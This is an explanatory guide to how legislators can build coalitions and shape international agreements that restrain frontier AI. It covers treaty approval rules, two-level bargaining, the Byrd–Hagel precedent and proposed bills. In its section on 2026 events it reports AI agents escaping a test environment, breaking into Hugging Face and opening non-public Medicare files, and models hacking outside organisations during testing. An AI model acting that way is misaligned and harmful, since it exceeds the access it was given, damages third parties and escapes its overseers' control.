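# How legislators can build coalitions and work with other governments to restrain frontier AI

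## What AI restraint means and who decides on it

AI restraint is any deliberate limit on building or releasing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The limit can be mild, such as a duty to test a system before release, or severe, such as a ban on building some systems. Two branches of government share the decision. The executive, led by a president or a prime minister, conducts foreign relations and signs agreements. Legislators, the members of a national, regional or European parliament or congress, write the laws that bind companies and approve funding for enforcement. Only a few companies can build frontier systems, most of them in the United States and China. These companies compete across borders, so anyone setting a limit in one country has to consider what other countries will do.

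### The terms

The frontier is hard to define in law because it keeps moving. In 2023, the signers of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The leading laboratories have since gone far past GPT-4, and a statute that drew the line there would now cover many ordinary products. Wording such as "the most capable systems" would keep up with the frontier, but a company could not tell in advance whether the law covered it. Legislators could instead use a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which a duty or prohibition begins to apply, but someone would have to do the measuring.

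Superintelligence usually means AI that would exceed human abilities across most domains. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026, define it more broadly to also include any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", Common Dreams reported. Read literally, the ban would cover a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in all others.

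A rival usage appeared the same week, when President Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because it "sounds much better" (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*). In official US texts, "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI, including systems already on sale. Legislators who borrow language from Washington, or offer language to it, should define the term in the text.

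Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, AI systems already write software and analyse experiments for the people who develop the next model. If they come to do most of that work, each generation could speed up development of the next, and gains would compound. There is no agreement on how much human involvement must disappear before the term applies. Casar's bill targets models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI's growing part in building its successors, and he thinks this process is already starting across the industry. A ban using Casar's definition might not apply to a laboratory where a person still approves each step,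 whereas a ban using Amodei's would cover work that every large laboratory does now.

A pause and pacing are two measures between a testing duty and a ban, and people often confuse them. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt with a stated end or review. Pacing means developing AI more slowly. As Amodei defines it, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

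### Who negotiates and who legislates

In most democracies, executives negotiate and sign international agreements, while legislators make law, approve spending, question ministers and often must approve treaties. How much legislators can force the executive to do depends on the relationship between the two branches.

American voters elect the president and Congress separately, and neither can remove the other over a disagreement about policy. The president negotiates and signs international agreements, but a formal treaty then needs approval from two thirds of the Senate. Congress writes the statutes, sets the budgets of the agencies that would test AI systems, and can summon officials and company executives to hearings. It can urge a president to open talks but cannot conduct them. It also cannot easily enact a law the president opposes, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both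 chambers.

The British government holds office only while it keeps the confidence of the House of Commons, and its ministers sit in Parliament. They negotiate treaties under powers inherited from the Crown, and Parliament gets a limited chance to object before ratification, the step by which the state accepts a signed treaty as binding. A treaty does not change domestic law by itself, so a promise to other governments to regulate British laboratories will usually need an Act of Parliament. Because ministers control most of the Commons timetable, a member outside the government gets furthest by persuading them, embarrassing them in questions and committee hearings, or credibly threatening to withhold a vote.

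The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Council also authorises talks on international agreements, the Commission usually conducts them, and most major agreements need the Parliament's consent. Member states remain responsible for national security, so their parliaments have a say over part of any AI agreement.

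### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and it found no effect on its customers' data. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident is weak evidence of destructive power but much stronger evidence of problems with control, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them and OpenAI detected the activity only on 19 July, six days after it ended.

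Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the website of Medicare, the public health insurance plan, in June and had opened non-public files. Global News reported that OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. This case may be more instructive for legislators outside the United States, because a government learned months late, and only from the company, that a foreign laboratory's system had opened its files.

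In the late-July statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical means and rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signers, who soon numbered more than 1,200, include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their request is narrower than much of the commentary suggested. They want the means to slow down to exist before anyone needs them, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause.

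They turned to a government because of a collective action problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does best for itself by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each carries on. A national law can solve this within one country by binding all its companies at once, but countries face the same problem with each other and have no common legislature. Not every signer wants to wait for governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

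OpenAI responded cautiously in July. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes a company post saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay asking for a slower pace now, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day. Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei.

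Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI's part in building new AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face agents behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic in more capable systems. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this is one well-placed person's forecast. He did not support the 2023 pause letter because, he argues, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, so extra time would have helped little. He argues that today's models do show what goes wrong, so a year or two of study could now be useful.

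His plan has three steps, and governments come into all of them:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asks governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
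- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, that is, check that the other side is keeping its word.

Ten days later Trump refused the international part, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 governments had just called for international oversight, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the same session to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, pointed out that the heads of the two leading American laboratories were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that their president was rejecting. Trump's reasons were partly competitive. He had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before, according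 to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. He also thinks the warnings about AI are false, and likened them to warnings about climate change.

The refusal had limits. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported Trump's promise to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. That department enforces existing law, so its power over frontier AI depends largely on what Congress has enacted. By the end of the month, the White House had also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei (2026) applauds these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The administration thus opposed an international regime over American AI, but not every arrangement with another government. Legislators who want more can pursue arrangements that stop short of such a regime.

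### What people disagree about

Those who want a ban or an immediate pause think that slower progress would still end in an uncontrollable system. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said of his bill. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that many years of slowdown are necessary before anyone could build superintelligence with very little risk. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. A slowdown in the United States alone would use up that lead before the safety work was done, so an international deal is probably indispensable. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would have the United States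 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

In his second essay, from the end of November, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and careful developers can make the risks very small. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. A country with a modest lead could do a year or two of extra work alone without losing that lead, but not a decade. Nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe, so there is no track record to support either estimate.

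One of the two main arguments against restraint is that a country that holds back gives its rivals the lead. Sanders replies that the United States and China would have to cooperate, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. A conditional commitment, a limit that a country accepts only while others keep a matching one, would answer much of this objection if each side could check the other's compliance. But each side distrusts the other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

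The other argument against restraint is that delay would mean lost lives and wealth, an objection that even a perfect treaty would not answer. In an older essay, the venture-capital firm a16z predicted that AI would greatly expand scientific discoveries and medicines, and even reduce deaths in war. Amodei accepts much of this. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Supporters of restraint have to hold that the danger they avert outweighs such losses. That is a fair position, but they should acknowledge the losses openly.

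Some critics distrust the whole framing. When the 2023 letter appeared, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender objected that it focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored misuse that was already happening.

Most of the best-known participants in this debate have a stake in the outcome. a16z invests in technology companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and he acknowledges that critics have accused his company of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules to suit itself. Legislators can take these interests into account and still consider the arguments. A chief executive's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough, and an investor's opposition is equally weak evidence that it is too strict.

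A legislator who wants restraint has several tasks, which overlap but fall into a rough order. The first is to learn how a legislature can change what its own government is able to agree abroad. The legislator then chooses a demand, since a call for audits and a call for a ban attract different allies, and builds a cross-party group that can carry it through committees and votes. Earlier cases in which national laws or resolutions limited a technology before any treaty did can guide this stage. Next, the legislator works with legislators in other countries, a rival government, and countries that have diplomatic influence but no leading laboratory. The last task is to check that everyone who made a commitment keeps it.

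## How a legislature changes what its government can agree abroad

The rules for approving an international agreement differ widely between countries, and within a country they depend on the agreement's legal form. The executive can often choose that form, which determines who votes on the agreement, if anyone does. A legislator who wants to influence an AI agreement should therefore find out early which form the executive intends to use.

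### Who has to approve what

In the United States, a formal treaty is the hardest kind of international agreement to approve. The president submits it to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can send it to the full Senate or decline to act, and a treaty it doesn't act on stays with the committee from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution that empowers the president to ratify it. The resolution needs two thirds of those present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, it needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block the treaty.

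Senators need only a simple majority to amend a treaty or attach reservations, which are conditions on what the United States accepts. Fifty-one senators could add a clause ending American obligations under an AI treaty if China refused inspections, although they could not approve the treaty itself on their own. The other countries would have to accept the new terms or reopen negotiations.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule. Congress may authorise a "congressional-executive agreement" (Mulligan 2018, *International Law and Agreements*), which passes like an ordinary law, by simple majorities of both houses. In practice, a simple majority is often too few in the Senate, where opponents can usually prolong debate on a bill until 60 senators vote to end it. A president can also make some executive agreements alone, without sending them to the Senate (National Archives, *Locating Information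 on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*). The AI incident hotline with China that the White House has been working towards could probably take this form, but a limit on training runs probably could not, unless existing law already let the president impose it on private companies. Many agreements need new legislation before they have any effect inside the country, which gives Congress a say even where it had no vote on the agreement.

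British ministers have more freedom. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 days on which both Houses sit before ratifying it. If the House of Lords votes against ratification, a minister can override it with a written statement of reasons. If the House of Commons votes against, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote against it again. In theory, the Commons could block ratification indefinitely by repeating this vote. Somers-Joce notes in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* that the Commons has never voted against a treaty under the Act. The Lords did so once, over the Rwanda asylum treaty in January 2024, but ministers overrode them in April and completed ratification the same day.

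The Commons has been inactive partly because ministers control its timetable. In early 2024 they turned down two committees that had asked for treaty debates within the 21 days. Ministers can also skip the procedure in exceptional cases, and it does not apply to agreements that are not binding in international law. A memorandum of understanding on AI testing would therefore escape it, however important the contents. In a March 2026 Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the committee that examines treaties, complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance. Parliament can still refuse to pass a law that a treaty requires. But Goldsmith (2025) argues in *Treaty scrutiny* that this is a poor substitute, because ministers have fixed the policy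 by then and many treaties need no new law.

The European Parliament's power of consent lets its members veto an international agreement but not amend it. The Parliament has already used this power on an AI convention covering human rights and democracy, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. EU governments authorised the convention's signature in 2024, and the Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 in a resolution entitled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. EU governments then concluded the agreement in April through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. According to Goldsmith, the need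 for the Parliament's consent also encourages cooperation and information sharing, and gives it far more influence over treaties than Westminster has.

Canada follows the British model, but through a policy rather than a law. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* (2008) requires ministers to table treaties, or present them to the House of Commons, with an explanatory memorandum before binding the country to them. Ministers then wait at least 21 sitting days, during which members can start a debate or ask for a vote, but the government makes the final decision. In October 2025 the Bloc Québécois member Mario Simard moved a bill to make the tabling and the waiting period legal duties (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development Act*, 2025). The bill would give members time and information, but not a veto.

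Britain and Canada are unusual in not requiring parliamentary approval of treaties. In PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, Goldsmith and the MP Emily Thornberry cite evidence that the constitutions of 148 countries require it for some or all treaties.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of how these approval rules affect negotiations. It describes a leader playing a "two-level game", bargaining both with foreign governments and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. A move that makes sense in one negotiation may be ruinous in the other. Each country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic decision-makers would accept if the alternative were no agreement. Countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

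Putnam uses "ratification" to cover both a formal vote and the cooperation of anyone who could wreck the agreement, such as a trade union or an army. The companies that own AI laboratories might be able to wreck an AI agreement, since inspectors would depend on their cooperation.

Suppose the strictness of an AI agreement runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban on frontier development). Country A would accept anything from 3 to 8, and country B anything from 2 to 6. Both would accept any deal from 3 to 6, and if the negotiators split the difference, they would settle at 4.5.

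Now A's legislature says it will approve nothing below 5. Only deals from 5 to 6 remain. B still prefers these to no agreement, so it can accept one, and the midpoint rises to 5.5. The legislature has made the agreement stricter without anyone in B changing their mind. Encouraged, it raises its demand to 7. B will not go above 6, so the talks fail, and each country keeps whatever limits it sets for itself.

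A could revive the talks by offering a concession, such as opening its laboratories to B's inspectors or selling B some computer chips it currently withholds. If B would accept limits of up to 8 in return, deals from 7 to 8 become possible.

| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| A's legislature demands at least 5 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
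| A's legislature demands at least 7 | 7 to 8 | 2 to 6 | none |
| A adds a concession to B | 7 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

The last row assumes that A's legislators also accept the concession. If the agreement would lose its majority in A by allowing chip sales to B, A's range disappears even as B's widens. Putnam therefore judges a concession by how much it improves the chance of approval, rather than by its total value to the country that receives it. A small benefit to undecided legislators can improve that chance more than a large one to people who already support the deal. President Carter's staff used this approach at home in the 1970s, offering wavering senators inducements such as public works projects to vote for the Panama Canal treaty.

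The example also assumes that A's legislators know B's limit, which they rarely will. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that decision-makers seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. Suppose B's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 8. A demand of 5 always succeeds, a demand of 6 succeeds two times in three, and a demand of 7 succeeds one time in three. If the parties settle exactly at A's demand, and failure counts as 0, a demand of 5 gives the highest average strictness, at 5, compared with 4 for a demand of 6 and about 2.3 for a demand of 7.

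This result assumes that each point of strictness is worth the same. Someone who believes, as Lifland does, that only many years of slowdown would make superintelligence safe may think a 5 is hardly better than nothing. That person could reasonably gamble on a 7, but a legislator who mainly wants testing and incident reports should not.

### Divided legislatures and reluctant leaders

Putnam shows that disagreement within a legislature can sometimes make an international deal easier. To adapt his arithmetic, imagine that governments could agree either on compulsory testing or on a cap on computing power. Of one country's legislators, 45 percent want testing but would rather have no agreement than a cap. Another 45 percent want a cap but would rather have no agreement than testing, which they think would only make the race look respectable. The last 10 percent prefer a cap but would accept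 either. Each option would beat no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the other country prefers. If 90 percent had wanted testing and opposed a cap, only testing would pass, and the negotiator would have one option.

The 1978 economic summit in Bonn is Putnam's main example of foreign pressure helping one side in a domestic dispute. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted the step for domestic reasons but lacked the support to get it adopted. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators invited foreigners to press them harder on oil imports. Legislators who favour AI restraint but lack a majority are in a similar position to those factions.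 A foreign government's offer to accept matching limits could win over colleagues who would never vote to limit their own country alone.

A legislature that wants a treaty still cannot make an unwilling leader negotiate. Putnam reports that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the US Senate would have approved the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused, and the treaty failed. Congress likewise could not force a treaty on a president who rejects international control of AI, as Trump did at the UN, however many votes the treaty might get. Legislators can make refusal politically riskier, because a leader whose own position is at risk may accept a deal he dislikes. Putnam's example is the American public's impatience to end the Vietnam War, which affected the agreement the Nixon administration reached in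 Paris, though few issues ever attract that much public pressure.

### Do tied hands help a negotiator?

In the worked example, A got a stricter agreement because its legislature refused to accept a weaker one. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument in 1960, in a passage that Putnam quotes: "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". If Congress has limited a president's legal authority, he can tell other governments that he would like to agree but cannot. Political scientists call this argument the Schelling conjecture.

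Putnam gives examples of governments citing domestic constraints in negotiations. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a territory that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government kept saying that it might lose the next election without a concession. The British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked.

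A legislative constraint helps a government in negotiations only if the other side believes it. In the Lords debate, Goldsmith said that peers had praised the value of being able to say "That will not wash in Westminster" in trade talks. But foreign negotiators can look up how often the Commons has blocked a treaty, and may doubt the claim. Giving Parliament a real veto would make it more convincing, which is a reason for ministers to consider reform even though they want flexibility to strike deals.

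The negotiator also has to convince the other side that the legislature will accept the deal on offer but refuse anything weaker. Before the Bonn summit, Carter asked Senator Robert Byrd to visit Chancellor Schmidt. The visit helped persuade Schmidt that Congress would not accept freeing oil prices immediately but that Carter could deliver it by 1981. A senior legislator was more credible on this point than a diplomat would have been. Legislators who bargain with foreign governments on their own, without such a request from the president, face legal and political limits.

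A legislature that limits what its negotiators can accept weakens their position if the other side doubts it will approve any agreement. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved at home. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs-valuation rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Partners who remember such episodes ask for more in return or do not bother to negotiate. Congress responded in a 1974 trade law by guaranteeing future trade deals a vote without amendments, in exchange for closer consultation with affected industries. It could offer the same for an AI agreement, giving up its power to amend the text in return for being consulted while negotiators draft it.

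Later research gives the conjecture mixed support. Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam collected case studies of two-level bargaining in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993). They found that leaders mostly preferred to keep their freedom of action and seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and that the tactic usually failed when they tried it.

Statistical studies give Schelling's argument more support. *In View of Ratification* (2002), by Simon Hug and Thomas König, found that in the talks that led to the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, governments facing tighter ratification constraints at home were better at getting proposals they disliked out of the text. *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics* (2012), by Teri Caraway, Stephanie Rickard and Mark Anner, found that International Monetary Fund loans between 1980 and 2000 carried milder conditions on wages, employment and labour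 law for democracies with stronger organised labour.

These two findings are encouraging, but they concern governments that used domestic opposition to avoid obligations. Legislators who want AI restraint need their government to secure obligations from other governments, and the findings may not apply to that task. Both studies also look only at deals that governments concluded, so they provide little evidence about how often a tight constraint prevents a deal.

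### Byrd–Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

In 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse-gas emissions, the US Senate set a condition that other countries would not meet. On 25 July, less than five months before the final session, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that set new emission limits for rich countries unless it also required specific, scheduled commitments from developing countries in the same period. It also declared that the country should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy.

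The resolution had no legal force, but 95 senators voted for it, which made the message clear because 34 could have defeated the treaty. By Schelling's logic, this should have strengthened the American negotiators, who could point to a unanimous Senate when asking China and India to accept limits.

The Senate's condition did not win commitments from developing countries. In Berlin in 1995, governments including the United States had already agreed that this round of talks would set no new commitments for those countries, which argued that the rich world had caused most of the problem and should act first. They would not accept any agreement that met the Senate's condition, and the United States was not offering a concession large enough to change that. The protocol that governments adopted in December 1997 bound only industrialised countries.

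The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 anyway but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001, President George W. Bush announced his opposition and cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against the protocol. The protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

It is uncertain how much of this the resolution caused. A treaty that exempted China and India might never have won 67 votes, in which case Byrd and Hagel only said so in advance. That could even have helped other governments by warning them not to count on American ratification. (They got no such clear warning before the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999.) But the resolution also gave later opponents a simple test that the protocol could never pass, and it made any senator who changed course look inconsistent.

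The Senate also set its condition late, two years after governments had settled who would take on commitments. If it had done so before the Berlin meeting, American diplomats could have fought for a different mandate or refused the one they got. Legislators who want to put conditions on an AI agreement would do better to state them before governments fix the scope of the talks.

A Byrd–Hagel resolution for AI is easy to imagine, since "no limits on us without limits on China" would attract both supporters and opponents of restraint. It would also be easier to satisfy than the original, because China has leading AI laboratories and an agreement between the two countries would presumably bind both from the start. A Senate that demanded only matching limits would leave its negotiators room to decide how to measure and check them. But if it also demanded, for example, unrestricted American inspections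 of Chinese data centres before the United States accepted any limit, it could rule out every agreement that China might sign. Some senators might vote for such a condition in order to prevent an agreement.

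## Deciding what to ask for

Legislators and campaigners have asked for measures ranging from a duty to report accidents to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stronger demands would usually prevent more harm, but they cost more and lose supporters. The exact wording can also matter a great deal, as it did with the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

### Reports and tests

Incident reporting, the mildest demand, requires companies to tell a government when their systems do something dangerous. California has required this of large developers since January 2026, and the EU requires it for the most powerful general-purpose models. A reporting law would not have kept an OpenAI agent out of Medicare's files in June. Australia could have learned of the breach sooner under such a law, but only if OpenAI had noticed it.

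Someone also has to decide what counts as an incident. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put a broad definition into S. 2938, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the definition includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", as well as attempts at any of these. Including attempts lets investigators learn from near misses, before anyone gets hurt. Reporting takes some staff time and causes companies some embarrassment, and officials would have to keep unrepaired weaknesses confidential. Few governments have much reason to refuse incident reporting, and even the Trump administration has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

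S. 2938 would also make testing compulsory. The Department of Energy would have to start an evaluation programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Tests before release could keep the public from getting a model that helps people make biological weapons. But a rule about release does not cover systems still inside a laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test environment. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would fill this gap by watching development from within, but they would expose a company's trade secrets to outsiders. The government would also have to compete with AI companies to hire testers.

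Both American parties have members who would accept something like this. In September, ten House members from the two parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The first title of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also covers frontier AI governance. The White House is the main obstacle. An executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June, Trump set up a process for companies to share models with the government before release, but it is voluntary.

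### Thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold confines such duties to systems that seem dangerous enough to justify them. Small companies escape the burden, which makes a bill easier to pass. Abilities are hard to measure, however, so most drafters have used the amount of computation that goes into training. A common approximation multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it learns from, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about

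6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This model would fall just below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. It would be far below the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938. The same model can be regulated, exempt or forbidden, depending on which proposal a legislature adopts. A threshold's effect depends on the duty attached to it. Computation is also only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on dangerous biological data could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements.

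Red lines ban specific AI uses or abilities, whatever the system's size. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left governments to choose the lines. Trump's speech at the UN a year later made the deadline very hard to meet.

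Some of these lines would cost companies almost nothing. For example, a state can promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons without giving up a commercial product. A ban on AI that improves itself would cost them much more, because the leading laboratories already use AI to build its successors. Banning an ability is also harder in practice than banning a use. A government can punish a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, but to ban the ability, it must test the model, and the developer may have to remove knowledge that is useful in medicine. The call attracted broad support partly because it did not settle these questions.

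### Halting development

Supporters of a moratorium hope to gain time for safety research and lawmaking. The drawbacks are that society forgoes whatever the halted work would have produced, and competitors that do not join have time to catch up. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Some companies may therefore accept a moratorium that takes effect only if others join, even if they would fight a unilateral one.

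Sanders's first attempt at a moratorium, a bill of 25 March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also halt upgrades, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

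But data centres bring in people who would never attend a meeting about superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose them. In November, voters considered roughly 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Landes warns against counting these as votes for limits on AI research, since people were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. A legislator can ask these voters for support on frontier AI but should not assume it.

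A ban on superintelligence is the strongest demand, although not everyone who calls for a ban wants it to be permanent. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar want a ban without those conditions.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version of the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause a much wider class of systems.

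The Sanders-Casar bill contains several red lines. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and would restrict systems that could help create it. It would also restrict some dangerous abilities. In his statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar names recursive self-improvement and the development of biochemical weapons among them.

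The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers repair faults in released models by training them further, so the ban on modification could stop them from fixing known defects unless the final text makes an exception for repairs.

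After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

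The bill's provisions on other countries are much weaker. It would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but a statement of policy cannot make a reluctant president negotiate. The American pause would begin whatever China did. In Putnam's terms, the United States would give up at the start a concession that China might have matched with a limit of its own. Lifland would answer that pausing first shows China that the offer is serious. A sponsor who wanted to keep some bargaining power could make the length of the pause or the level of the threshold depend on what other countries do.

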